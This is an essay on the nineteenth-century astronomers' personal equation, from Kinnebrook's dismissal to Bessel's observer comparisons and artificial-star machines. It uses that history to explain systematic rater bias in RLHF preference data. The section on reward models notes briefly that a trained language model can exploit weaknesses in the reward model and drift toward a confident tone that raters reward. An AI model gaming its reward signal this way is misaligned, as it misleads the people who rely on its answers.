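# Correcting systematic rater bias in human feedback: lessons from the personal equation

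## Constant errors in observers and raters

The personal equation is the steady amount by which one observer's readings differ from another's, or from the true value, when they measure the same thing. The term comes from nineteenth-century astronomy. Skilled astronomers who timed the same star consistently disagreed by fractions of a second, and occasionally by more than a second. They spent much of the century measuring these differences, subtracting them from their results and redesigning their instruments to remove them. Psychologists then took up the problem. Schaffer (1988), in *Astronomers Mark Time*, notes that Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first laboratory of experimental psychology, used it as a model for his experiments on reaction time.

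AI developers now face a similar problem. They train and test language models partly on the judgements of raters, people who assess what a model writes. Raters also differ in consistent ways. One gives high marks to nearly everything, another prefers longer answers, and a model trained on their judgements can learn these biases along with whatever it learns about quality.

### Timing a star

A transit is the moment a star crosses a wire in a telescope mounted to swing only in the plane of the meridian, the line that runs north to south through the point overhead. Because the Earth spins at a steady rate, each star crosses that line at the same time every day by a clock set to the stars. The Greenwich Meridian's *The Airy Transit Circle* explains two uses of this fact. The time of transit gives a star's right ascension, the celestial counterpart of longitude. If astronomers already know a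 star's position well, they can use its transit to find how far their clock has strayed. In 1851 Greenwich observed 67 of these "clock stars", and Greenwich Mean Time ultimately came from the clock they were used to correct.

Small errors in time became errors in distance, since longitude is a difference in local time. Knox, a retired officer of the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, puts four seconds of time at about 6,000 feet on the equator, which makes a tenth of a second about 150 feet. An error of that size mattered to people fixing the position of an observatory, though a ship's captain could ignore it. According to Museums Victoria, when Australian observatories set out in 1883 to determine their longitudes more accurately, their observers typically differed by no more than a quarter to a third of a second, but the astronomers still had to adjust for the difference.

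*Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* (Mollon and Perkins, 1996) describes the eye-and-ear method for timing a star as it crossed a wire in the telescope. The clock beat only once a second, so the observer had to estimate the tenths. He looked at the clock, then put his eye to the telescope and counted beats by ear. He noted how far the star was from the wire at the last beat before it crossed and at the first beat after. If the star was three units short of the wire at beat 14 and seven units past it at beat 15, he wrote down 14.3. The Greenwich telescope had five wires, and he combined the five readings into one time. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, believed the result was accurate to about a tenth of a second.

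This task requires a person to match a sound to a moving point of light. Whewell, the historian of science, wrote in 1858 that this habit works differently in different observers, so one notes the same event slightly earlier or later than another "in every case". He also explained that the correction was called the "personal equation" because astronomers used "equation" for any correction that brings regularity out of irregularity, and this one was specific to a person.

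### Two kinds of error

A constant error repeats in the same direction and does not shrink as judgements accumulate. A variable error is scatter around a judge's own average, and it does shrink when someone averages the judgements. For a single observer, reading number $i$ of an event that truly happened at time $t$ is

$$x_i = t + c + e_i,$$

where $c$ is the constant error and $e_i$ is the variable error, which is as likely to be early as late. Averaging $n$ readings leaves $c$ alone. The scatter of the average, its standard error, is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the scatter of one reading.

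Mollon and Perkins found that in May 1794 the time Maskelyne recorded between one wire and the next had a median standard deviation of 0.269 seconds. Each interval depends on two readings, so the standard deviation of a single reading must have been somewhat less than 0.2 seconds, and that of an average of five somewhat less than 0.1. Considering scatter alone, it was reasonable for him to trust the average to a tenth of a second.

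If an observer's readings have a scatter of 0.1 seconds, averaging 100 of them reduces the standard error to $0.1/\sqrt{100} = 0.01$ seconds. But if the observer also records everything 0.8 seconds late, the size of the discrepancy over which Maskelyne dismissed his assistant in 1796, the average is still 0.8 seconds late. The root-mean-square error, counting both kinds of error, is 0.806 seconds for one reading and 0.800 for a hundred. The extra 99 readings barely reduce the total error, although the published result would carry an uncertainty of only 0.01 seconds.

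Close agreement among an observer's readings does not show that they are free of constant error. Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, the Königsberg astronomer who later conducted the first systematic study of differences between observers, made this point about instruments. In a passage reproduced in *Constant differences* (Hoffmann, 2007), he wrote that constant and random errors are independent and that the size of one cannot be inferred from the size of the other.

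What about adding more observers? Many astronomers thought that this would work, because each person's constant error would become one more random draw in a larger pool. The psychologist James McKeen Cattell disagreed. Cattell, in *On Errors of Observation*, a paper he read in 1892, argued that human perception and movement are more uniform than they are variable, so that the combined personal equations of all the astronomers in the world would still contain a constant error. His argument is easier to see after splitting $c$ in two. For observer $j$,

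$$c_j = b + d_j,$$

where $b$ is the shared bias, the part that all observers have in common, and $d_j$ is that observer's own departure from it. If the departures scatter by 0.3 seconds, averaging nine observers brings that part down to 0.1. But if people in general are 0.2 seconds late, then nine observers are 0.2 seconds late together, and so are nine thousand.

Astronomers used the name "personal equation" for two quantities, which the same split separates. Rogers, in *On the Variability of Personal Equation in Transit Observations* (1869), defined the absolute personal equation as the interval that habitually separates the actual transit from the observed one. The relative personal equation of two observers is the difference between their absolute equations. The absolute equation is $b + d_j$, and the relative equation is $d_1 - d_2$ because the shared bias $b$ cancels. Two observers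 therefore cannot learn $b$ by comparing their observed times with each other; they need an independent source for the true time.

A constant error is sometimes harmless. In an 1821 letter to Bessel that Hoffmann cites, the astronomer Bernhard Nicolai pointed out that an observer who is late by the same amount for every star leaves the intervals between stars intact. A second observer taking over partway through a series can distort those intervals, so Nicolai concluded that observers must not relieve each other.

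### From judgements to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. This helps only up to a point, because qualities such as tone, safety or creativity rarely have one correct version to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that using human judgements at this point is practical, because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

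Raters give two main kinds of judgement: ratings, which score one response on a scale, say from 1 to 5, and comparisons, which record which of two responses is better. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data*, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. Raters often also state how strongly they prefer one response. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale for this, with no option for a tie, but the developers reduced each answer to which response was preferred before training on it.

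To turn comparisons into scores, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability, and no longer the scatter of a reading. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the probability that A wins is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same probability. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary and, as Liu and colleagues note, only differences between scores are identifiable, meaning that the data can determine them.

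A reward model is trained on human judgements to score responses. Developers typically build one from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They adjust it until its scores make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from where it started, since it could otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model. This second stage makes a constant error in the judgements more serious than a wrong entry in a star catalogue, because if the reward model scores responses higher for a confident tone, the training will push the language model towards that tone.

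Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It applies the same logistic formula to a reward implied by the model's own probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO still has the problem of combining raters who disagree.

As of 2026, human judgements are one of several training signals. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* distinguishes questions that have a right answer from those that don't. For a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program can often check the result, and developers reward the model for passing the check. They use preferences for questions without a right answer, such as which of two poems is better. Developers also use model judges, which are AI models that score or compare responses in place of a human rater. Lambert's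 chapter describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown. Human comparisons are also used to evaluate models, as on the public site Arena, which shows users two anonymous responses and asks them to pick the better one. The company behind Arena reached annualized revenue of about 100 million dollars in 2026, partly by selling such tests to businesses.

This division of labour makes a rater's absolute error harder to measure. Developers could measure it most easily on tasks with an answer key, but automatic checks are taking over those tasks and leaving human raters with the ones that have no key.

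### Where the rater drops out

The standard way of fitting a reward model is to choose the scoring function $r$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_k, y_k^{+}) - r(x_k, y_k^{-})\big),$$

where $x_k$ is the prompt in comparison number $k$, $y_k^{+}$ is the response that the rater preferred and $y_k^{-}$ is the one the rater rejected. No symbol in the formula stands for the rater. One could shuffle the names attached to all $N$ comparisons and get the same reward model. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a paper that proposes a correction rater by rater, describes the result as a fit to an average rater who matches no actual individual.

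*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out the step at which this happens. Each rater has some probability of preferring A to B, but the pooled data reflect only the average of these probabilities, and developers fit the reward model to that average. Suppose one rater puts A three points ahead and so prefers it 95% of the time, while a second is indifferent and prefers it 50% of the time. If both judge equally often, A wins about 73% of the comparisons. That is almost the same as in the earlier example, so the reward model will put A about one point ahead. This matches neither rater's view and is below the midpoint of their scores, 1.5.

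Pooling can also hide a disagreement completely. If half the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the pooled probability is 50%, the same as if every rater had chosen at random.

Each rater thus counts as a noisy copy of one average rater, and every steady difference between raters counts as random scatter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Cattell attacked a very similar belief in 1892, and it is no sounder for raters if they share a bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most raters do that, hiring more of them will only reinforce the mistake in the reward model.

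Comparisons remove one kind of constant error. A rater's harshness cancels because it applies to both responses, just as lateness cancelled for Nicolai's lone observer. But a preference for long or confident responses remains, because it favours one response over the other. Preference datasets also routinely break Nicolai's rule, since different people judge different comparisons within the same series.

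An astronomer who consistently recorded a star's crossing late was wrong, because the star crossed the wire at a particular instant whether or not anyone recorded it correctly. When two raters consistently disagree about a poem, it is much less clear that either has made an error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats raters as random draws from a target population, and on that view the choice of population affects what counts as a good answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* goes further and compares standard reward learning to a hidden social welfare function, an unstated rule for weighing one person's preferences against another's. Subtracting a rater's personal equation might therefore remove a bias or discard that person's preferences. This leaves open which of the astronomers' corrections can be used on judgments of text quality.

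## Comparing observers with one another

An astronomer using the eye-and-ear method could make several kinds of mistake, each of which left a different pattern in his records. He read the second from the clock face and counted on from there, so attaching the wrong number to a beat would shift every reading by a whole second. He matched each beat to a position of the star, and habitually matching it to a slightly wrong position would shift every reading by a fraction of a second. He then converted two distances into tenths of a second, and could favour some digits over others. At Greenwich, according to Mollon and Perkins, he had an average of 39.5 seconds between wires to slide the eyepiece sideways and prepare for the next reading. Averaging the readings from the five wires reduced only the errors in the tenths.

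### Maskelyne and Kinnebrook

David Kinnebrook became Maskelyne's assistant in May 1794. In 1795 he began to record transits about half a second later than Maskelyne did, and by January 1796 the gap had grown to 0.8 seconds. Maskelyne dismissed him that winter. In the published observations, Maskelyne described him as diligent and useful in other respects, but unlikely ever to get over the error. He supposed Kinnebrook had given up the approved method for "some irregular and confused method of his own".

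Maskelyne used himself as the standard, but a gap of 0.8 seconds could equally come from an assistant 0.8 seconds late, a master 0.8 seconds early, or an assistant 0.4 seconds late and a master 0.4 seconds early. Anger, in *Grundzüge der neueren astronomischen Beobachtungs-Kunst*, an 1847 survey of observing practice, remarks that the case was isolated at the time, so astronomers treated the deviation as a mistake.

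Kinnebrook's error was also probably not a simple lag. Mollon and Perkins had no outside measure of when the stars crossed the wires, so they searched the manuscript transit book for patterns within each man's readings, including how often each digit appeared in the tenths of a second. An observer who estimates tenths without bias should record all ten digits about equally often. Maskelyne favoured 0, 2 and 3, and by May 1794 he was also avoiding the larger digits. In the autumn of 1794 Kinnebrook often rounded to the whole second and almost never wrote a 1. A year later, shortly before his dismissal, he was rounding most of his entries.

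Kinnebrook's timings were becoming more erratic as well as later. The intervals he recorded between successive wires had a median standard deviation of 353 milliseconds in October 1794 and 461 milliseconds in October 1795, compared with 269 for Maskelyne. A constant lag cannot produce this change, because it delays both ends of an interval equally and leaves its length the same.

Rounding could explain much of the extra scatter. If an observer rounds every reading to the nearest second, the rounding errors spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.289 seconds. An interval depends on two readings, so rounding alone would give it a standard deviation of $0.289 \times \sqrt{2}$, about 0.41 seconds. Rounding to the nearest second would not make him late on average, but always writing down the first beat after the crossing would make him late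 by about half a second.

Psychologists have usually attributed the discrepancy to attention. People perceive an event they are attending to as earlier than a simultaneous event they are not attending to, an effect called prior entry. In modern experiments, this effect is only 50 to 100 milliseconds. Bessel suggested that switching attention between the clock and the star takes time. A switch may take around 300 milliseconds, so two observers who switched in opposite directions could differ by perhaps 600. Mollon and Perkins think that neither explanation is enough, because Kinnebrook's readings were not just Maskelyne's shifted later. They suggest that he remembered the beat as closer to the moment when the wire hid the star than it really was, much as people who hear a click during a spoken sentence tend to place it at the break between two clauses. That would fit the whole-second entries,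 but it remains a conjecture.

Copies of Kinnebrook's letters to his family, which reached the Royal Greenwich Observatory in 1985, complicate Maskelyne's account of the dismissal. Kinnebrook had broken a wire in the transit instrument and annoyed Maskelyne by writing to the astronomer William Herschel about a comet. He also suspected Maskelyne of planning to marry him to a Mrs Wilkinson. He declined to pursue the match in January 1796 and lost his post within a fortnight. Mollon and Perkins conclude that the stated reason for the dismissal was sound but may not have been the real one.

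In *A Vitious Way of Observing*, Lund (2023) finds that the letters also describe a months-long argument about the observations. Lund argues that Maskelyne failed to understand the problem, and that astronomers might have discovered the personal equation 20 years earlier if he had taken his assistant's side seriously. The letters are good evidence that Kinnebrook did not simply accept Maskelyne's times as correct, but the claim about an earlier discovery is harder to support. Kinnebrook's lag and scatter were both growing, and he had largely stopped estimating tenths, so it would have been easy to dismiss his readings as careless work. To show that careful observers also differ, someone had to compare two people whose readings were each consistent.

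### Bessel's comparisons

Bessel learned of the case from a history of the Greenwich observatory published in 1816. In a letter of January 1819, which Hoffmann reproduces, he accepted that an observer might always record transits early or late. But at first he believed that observers could train themselves to judge transits correctly, and he said in the letter that he had taken great trouble to do so.

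In December 1820 he compared himself at Königsberg with the Finnish astronomer Henrik Walbeck. Two people cannot look through one eyepiece at the same time, so they observed on different nights, and between nights the clock might gain or lose. Anger explains how the observers dealt with this. On the first night Bessel times one star and Walbeck another. On the second they swap stars. Each star should cross the wire at the same clock time on both nights, apart from whatever the clock has gained, which we can call $g$. Write $c_B$ and $c_W$ for the two men's constant errors, with a positive number meaning late. For the star that Bessel timed first, the recorded time moves by

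$$u = (c_W - c_B) + g,$$

and for the star that Walbeck timed first it moves by

$$u' = (c_B - c_W) + g.$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes the clock's gain, and halving the result gives the difference between the observers:

$$c_W - c_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(u - u').$$

In practice they used several stars rather than two. Anger gives the results in seconds:

| Nights in December 1820 | Bessel first, then Walbeck ($u$) | Walbeck first, then Bessel ($u'$) | Walbeck later than Bessel by |
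|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | +1.93 | −0.36 | 1.145 |
| 17–19 | +1.00 | −0.97 | 0.985 |
| 19–20 | +1.10 | −0.92 | 1.010 |
| 20–22 | +1.96 | −0.09 | 1.025 |

The four results for the difference between the two men average 1.041 seconds. Their standard deviation is about 0.07 seconds, so the standard error of the average is roughly 0.036 seconds. Bessel similarly wrote that the figure could hardly be off by more than a few hundredths of a second. Half the sum of $u$ and $u'$ gives the clock's gain, which ranged from 0.015 to 0.935 seconds and so varied far more than the difference between the two men.

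He also compared himself with Friedrich Argelander, who recorded transits 1.223 seconds later than he did. These differences were larger than the one that had led to Kinnebrook's dismissal, and nobody suspected these astronomers of carelessness.

When Bessel published his findings in 1823, he argued that such differences must be involuntary. Stars and wires look perfectly sharp in a good telescope, and at a magnification of 60 or 80 a star visibly moves a long way in one second, so observers felt sure of their times to within one or two tenths of a second. Kinnebrook must also have wanted to record his transits earlier, to come closer to what everyone took to be correct, but he had not managed to. Bessel concluded that two observers can differ by a constant amount well beyond their random uncertainty, and that they cannot remove this difference even if they want to.

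Hoffmann points out that Bessel never called this the "personal equation". He wrote of an "involuntary constant difference", and the more familiar name became attached to his report in the 1870s, when an editor reprinted it under that heading. Bessel's wording was more exact, because he had measured a difference between two observers and could not say how much of it came from each.

Anger found it remarkable that Bessel was so early compared with everyone else, and doubted that anyone would ever discover the reason. Rudolf Wolf, a Swiss astronomer and historian of the subject, later suggested that Bessel counted whole seconds differently from his colleagues. Taking one second off the differences leaves Walbeck 0.041 seconds later than Bessel and Argelander 0.223 seconds later. These gaps are about the size of the differences between Australian observers in 1883.

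A test that Bessel made on himself gives this idea some support. He recorded transits 0.494 seconds later with a chronometer that beat half-seconds than with a clock that beat whole seconds. If he was habitually one beat out, halving the length of the beat should have moved his error from about a second early to about half a second early, which is almost exactly the shift he found. The test is not conclusive, because some other error that grew with the length of the beat could also explain the result. But it does show that Bessel's constant error depended partly on his equipment.

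A rater who misunderstands which end of a scale is "good", or who treats 3 as a failing mark when everyone else treats it as average, may give ratings that differ greatly and consistently from those of colleagues while agreeing with them about the responses. Clearer instructions might fix that, but they are much less likely to fix a difference in what the raters notice or value.

### What shared stars can reveal

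The reasoning so far rests on the earlier model of a reading, extended to several stars and observers. What observer $j$ records for star $i$ is still a true time plus a constant error plus noise,

$$x_{ij} = t_i + c_j + e_{ij},$$

which assumes that an observer is early or late by the same amount for every star. If observers 1 and 2 both time star $i$, the difference between their readings is

$$x_{i1} - x_{i2} = (c_1 - c_2) + (e_{i1} - e_{i2}).$$

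Averaging over many stars reduces the noise and leaves $c_1 - c_2$, the relative personal equation.

The true time has dropped out, so the comparison cannot show who is right. Suppose Bessel had no error and Walbeck was 1.041 seconds late. Their records would look exactly the same if Walbeck had no error, Bessel was 1.041 seconds early, and every star crossed the wire 1.041 seconds later than the first account supposes. In general, one can add any number $k$ to every observer's error, subtract it from every true time, and leave every reading unchanged:

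$$(t_i - k) + (c_j + k) = t_i + c_j.$$

No amount of data of this kind can determine $k$. Each new observer adds one more difference to measure but also one more unknown error, so four observers have four constant errors and only three independent differences. To determine $k$, astronomers needed outside information, such as an artificial star whose crossing time they knew. Preference data have a similar limit, because a bias that every rater shares looks the same in the data as quality.

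Majority agreement does not establish which observer is right either. Bessel's times were earlier than those of Walbeck, Argelander and the Dorpat astronomer Wilhelm Struve, who were all much closer to one another than to him. Wolf's suggestion makes it more plausible that Bessel was the one in error, because it gives a reason to think he counted oddly. The other three men's agreement would not be enough by itself, because, as Cattell argued, they could share a bias.

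The stars have to be shared as well. If one observer times only star 1 and another times only star 2, and nobody knows where either star is, the difference between their readings is

$$x_{11} - x_{22} = (t_1 - t_2) + (c_1 - c_2) + (e_{11} - e_{22}).$$

One observer's records alone are not enough to tell whether the star or the observer was late. Ratings have the same problem. Suppose one rater gives an average score of 4.2 and another gives 3.4. If they rated different responses, the first may be more generous or may have been given better responses. If both rated the same 50 responses, the 0.8-point gap comes from the raters, apart from noise. Giving each rater thousands of responses does not help if nobody else rates them. Assigning responses at random helps because it makes the two sets similar on average, but some of the gap will still be due to chance.

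Not every pair of observers needs to have timed the same stars. Two observers can also be compared through a chain of others, provided each observer in the chain has timed some of the same stars as the next. If such chains connect all the observers, the data determine all the differences between them. If the observers fall into two groups with no stars in common, the data can be used to compare observers within each group, but not to determine whether one whole group is later than the other.

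### Struve by two routes

Bessel used links of this kind to compare himself with Struve without sitting down beside him. Walbeck had observed with both men, and Struve recorded transits 0.242 seconds earlier than Walbeck. The difference between Bessel and Struve is then

$$c_B - c_S = (c_B - c_W) - (c_S - c_W) = -1.041 - (-0.242) = -0.799,$$

so Bessel was 0.799 seconds earlier than Struve.

Bessel also used the chain to predict how Argelander would compare with Struve. If Struve was 0.80 seconds later than Bessel and Argelander was 1.22 seconds later than Bessel, then Argelander should be 0.42 seconds later than Struve. Bessel wrote this to Struve in May 1823, shortly before Argelander was due to visit Dorpat. He added that one could hardly doubt the figure, because all the observations agreed so well.

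But when Struve and Argelander made the comparison, they differed by only 0.202 seconds. Going from Bessel to Struve by way of Argelander therefore gives

$$c_B - c_S = (c_B - c_A) - (c_S - c_A) = -1.223 - (-0.202) = -1.021.$$

Argelander was 0.182 seconds later than Walbeck according to Bessel's comparisons, but 0.040 seconds earlier according to Struve's. The two routes therefore differ by 0.222 seconds.

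Chance alone looks like a poor explanation for this mismatch. The mismatch involves all four comparisons, and independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If each comparison was about as precise as the one between Bessel and Walbeck, with a standard error near 0.036 seconds, their combined standard error would be $0.036 \times \sqrt{4}$, or about 0.07 seconds. The mismatch is about three times that. This calculation is rough because the estimate of precision is based on only four results.

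The dates suggest another explanation. Bessel and Walbeck compared themselves in December 1820, and the route through Walbeck describes the observers at around that time. Struve and Argelander compared themselves in the summer of 1823. The additive model gives each person a constant error, so it treats these measurements as if they were all made on the same day. If the difference between Bessel and Struve grew by about 0.2 seconds in between, each route could have given the correct difference for the time when the astronomers measured it.

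Bessel took it this way. "We vary among ourselves!" he wrote to Struve in July 1823, adding that the same thing had happened to Maskelyne and Kinnebrook. But the comparisons do not show who had changed. A shift in Bessel's habits would produce the same mismatch as an equal and opposite shift in Struve's, and so would a change in Argelander between his two comparisons. Nor do the comparisons rule out an effect of the equipment. If a feature of the Dorpat telescope made everyone equally late, the delay would cancel, because each comparison put two people at the same instrument, but an effect that was larger for Argelander than for Struve would remain. Bessel's test with the half-second chronometer shows that equipment effects could be large.

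Without Argelander's visit to Dorpat, nobody would have noticed any of this. A simple chain always gives an answer, and the answer contains no sign that one of the links has gone wrong. A closed loop allows a check, because the differences around it should add up to zero. Around this one they come to

$$1.041 - 0.242 + 0.202 - 1.223 = -0.222.$$

Developers comparing raters can build in the same check by assigning them more shared items than the minimum and recording the time of each judgement.

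Bessel had told a colleague that he had trained himself out of the error, but four years later he no longer believed it. In the same July letter he said that he certainly did not observe correctly, and that at least two of the other three observers did not either. None of them had a better claim to being correct than the others, so astronomers could not rely on absolute times.

### The standard observer

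If nobody can say who is right, one option is to choose somebody and convert everyone else's readings to match. Call this standard observer 0. The correction subtracts observer $j$'s difference from the standard:

$$x_{ij} - (c_j - c_0) = t_i + c_0 + e_{ij}.$$

Every reading now contains the same constant error, $c_0$, whoever made it. That removes Nicolai's objection to letting observers relieve each other within a series. According to Museums Victoria, astronomers at Melbourne Observatory timed the same stars, compared their personal equations and adjusted their observations to a common standard. For the longitude work of 1883, Pietro Baracchi travelled to each Australian observatory to compare himself with its main observers, which linked people who never observed together.

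A travelling observer can link ten observatories with ten comparisons, instead of the 45 needed to pair each with every other, but the results depend heavily on that one person staying consistent. If Baracchi had become a tenth of a second slower halfway through his journey, the observers he met afterwards would have seemed a tenth of a second faster than they were. Returning to the first observatory at the end and repeating the comparison would reveal the change.

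The choice of standard observer doesn't affect the intervals between stars, but it changes every absolute time. Each transit would be 1.041 seconds later in a catalogue reduced to Walbeck than in the same catalogue reduced to Bessel. Using the average of all the observers as the standard avoids relying on one unusual person, but it replaces $c_0$ with the average of their constant errors, which still includes any bias they share.

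Correcting to a standard also introduces a small constant error. Suppose an astronomer subtracts 1.041 seconds from each of Walbeck's readings when the real difference was 1.00 seconds. Every corrected reading is then 0.041 seconds too early. Timing more stars will not reduce this error, but a better comparison between the two observers would. A correction is therefore worth making when the difference between observers is clearly larger than the uncertainty in measuring it. That was true of Bessel and Walbeck, whose difference was nearly 30 times its uncertainty. It is much less certain for a rater who shares only a handful of items with any other rater.

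Astronomers did not need an absolute time for much of their work. Anger explains that they fixed the positions of the fundamental stars, which they used as reference points for the rest, by comparing them with the Sun. A single observer timed both with the same error, so the error cancelled in the difference. Anger also reports that observers showed no constant disagreement in reading the engraved circles that gave a star's height. For Anger, the main practical benefit of Bessel's discovery was that observatories would stop mixing different people's transits at the same telescope, as they had often done. Hoffmann likewise finds that astronomers could usually avoid the problem by simple means. He identified only 12 measurements of differences between observers from 1823 to 1832, and just four of those were part of regular astronomical work.

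Other tasks had no such protection. To find a difference in longitude, astronomers at two places could each record the local time at which the Moon covered the same star, but any error in an observer's local time directly affected the result. Anger thought an observer could discover and remove his own error if he had a second way of finding the time, accurate enough to check the first and independent of the transit telescope. He proposed measuring the heights of known stars in the east and west with a different instrument, and thought that a large observatory might at least try it.

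## Measuring a judge against a known answer

Anger's proposal required a second instrument accurate enough to check the transit telescope. About forty years after Bessel's first comparisons, astronomers began to use a more direct method. They built artificial stars, moving points of light or paper that crossed a wire at an instant recorded by a machine. Subtracting that instant from the observer's reading gives the observer's error. Over $n$ crossings, the estimate of observer $j$'s constant error is

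$$\hat{c}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{ij} - t_i).$$

The model is the same as in Bessel's comparisons, but the machine supplies each true time $t_i$, which determines the number $k$ that those comparisons could not. An observer working alone can therefore measure his absolute personal equation, including any bias he shares with everyone else.

### Artificial stars

*Exit the Frog, Enter the Human* (Canales, 2001) describes how Adolph Hirsch, director of the observatory at Neuchâtel in Switzerland, and Émile Plantamour of Geneva set out in 1861 to find the difference in longitude between their observatories. To compare their timing, one man timed a star across the first ten wires of a telescope and the other across the last ten, and then they swapped. The difference between their timings kept changing. As with Bessel and Struve, the comparison could not show which man had changed, so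 Hirsch began to measure people one at a time.

Hirsch's first instrument was the Hipp chronoscope, an electrically controlled clock that could measure a thousandth of a second. *Time and noise* (Schmidgen, 2003) describes the experiment. A ball fell onto a board, and the impact started the clock. On hearing the sound, the subject pressed a telegraph key to stop the clock. Hirsch had already checked the chronoscope by timing falling balls, whose speed he could calculate, and found an average error of no more than two thousandths of a second.

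Hirsch also compared the chronoscope with a pendulum, which required him to work the switch by hand at the start and end of a ten-second interval. He admitted that this let his own "physiological incertitude" into the calibration. A steady delay in his reactions would have cancelled between the start and the end, and averaging nearly fifty repetitions would have made the scatter of the average about seven times smaller than that of a single measurement.

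A person's reaction time to a sound is still a poor guide to how he will time a star, because he can watch the star approach the wire and start to press the key before it arrives. Hirsch and Plantamour later found that some observers anticipated the crossing this way, while others waited until they saw the wire cut the star in half. Hirsch asked the chronoscope's maker, Matthäus Hipp, for a machine that would send an artificial star across the wires of a telescope, and announced his first results with it in April 1863.

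Charles Wolf of the Paris Observatory (not the Rudolf Wolf who tried to explain Bessel's early readings) built a similar machine late that year. *Wolf (1865)*, Williams's synopsis of Wolf's paper, describes a mirror that projected star images moving at a known speed. Wolf averaged 40 readings to find an observer's error. He preferred the eye-and-ear method to the chronograph, a device that recorded the moment the observer pressed a key. Errors were smaller at first with the chronograph, but Wolf thought that hand movement made them vary, and that eye-and-ear observations were better for training astronomers. With practice he reduced his own error from about 0.30 seconds to 0.11 seconds, but he could not get it any lower.

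This improvement may not have carried over to real stars, because Wolf worked out his error after each series and could have learned to do well only on the machine. A separate check on real stars would be needed to find out. Wolf was confident in training, and compared astronomers to musicians who learn to play at the instant the conductor's baton moves. Williams objects that a baton marks a repeated beat, whereas a star's crossing is a single event that the observer has to place between beats.

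Wolf and Hirsch disagreed about what to do with a measured error. Wolf wanted to train observers until their errors became constant, and then subtract what was left. Hirsch thought that the error depended on how tired a person was and that training therefore could not make it constant. He compared the human body to a precision instrument whose correction has to be measured repeatedly. According to Canales, Hirsch accepted that Wolf's machine was almost identical to his own and objected mainly to Wolf's interpretation of the results.

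Greenwich later built a much larger machine, which Christie, the Astronomer Royal, presented in 1887 in *Description of the Personal Equation Machine of the Royal Observatory, Greenwich*. He wanted the test to be as close as possible to ordinary observing, so observers used the same telescope they used for real stars. Clockwork carried a metal plate along rails in front of a mirror. Pinholes in the plate let light through and served as stars of different brightness, and a larger opening served as the Sun or Moon. When each pinhole reached the position of a wire, two platinum studs touched and sent a signal to the chronograph.

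An assistant still had to line up the studs with the wires by stopping the artificial star where the studs touched, then moving the telescope's wire until it appeared to cut the star in half. An assistant who habitually placed the wire a little to one side would put a constant error into the "true" time. Christie used an eyepiece with a prism that could reverse the image, so that an error to the left in one view would become an error to the right in the other and the two would cancel.

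### From the observatory to the laboratory

Hirsch also divided the total delay, which he called "physiological time", into three parts: a sensation travels to the brain, the brain turns it into an act of will, and a command travels to the muscles. To isolate the first part, he compared a friend's reactions to a stimulus on the hand and on the foot. The reaction to the foot took nearly twice as long, and Hirsch attributed most of the difference to the longer nerve. From this he calculated that nerve signals travel at 34 metres per second. The summary he had read of Hermann von Helmholtz's experiments on people gave about 54, so he asked physiologists to repeat the work.

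The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used the same kind of subtraction to time a mental process. In experiments that his student Johan Jacob de Jaager published in 1865, a subject received a mild electric shock to one foot and responded with the hand on the same side. Responses took about a fifteenth of a second longer when the subject did not know in advance which foot would be shocked, and so had to identify the side and choose a hand first. Donders took this difference to be the time needed for the extra mental steps.

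Subtraction works only if adding a step leaves all the others unchanged. If uncertainty about the side also makes the subject slower to move his hand, the difference includes some of that delay. Later experiments showed that added steps can alter the rest of the task, so Donders's figure may not be the duration of a single mental operation.

Wundt's complication experiment was closer to the eye-and-ear method. A pendulum moved a pointer along a scale and set off a sound when the pointer reached a position known to the experimenter. The subject reported where the pointer had seemed to be when the sound occurred. If the pointer was moving at 40 degrees a second and the subject's answer was off by 5 degrees, the error in time would be 5/40, or one eighth of a second.

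Wundt arrived at a value of one eighth of a second with his early pendulum apparatus. Schmidgen reports that Wundt took it for a psychological constant, a natural unit for the time between one idea and the next. He had to give up much of this claim after his Leipzig laboratory opened in 1879, because reaction times measured there with the chronoscope varied greatly between people and between stimuli. Wundt's laboratory could measure the errors of particular people on particular tasks, but it could not give astronomers a single figure that applied to everyone.

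The psychologist Edwin Boring held that the personal equation was a psychological problem "at bottom", which had puzzled astronomers until physiologists and psychologists explained it. Simon Schaffer argues in *Astronomers Mark Time* that astronomers brought differences between observers under control through strict management, without the help of psychology. The directors of large observatories divided up the work, mechanized part of it and closely supervised their staff. At Greenwich, George Airy had his assistants clock on and follow a strict timetable, and he had their observations processed promptly.

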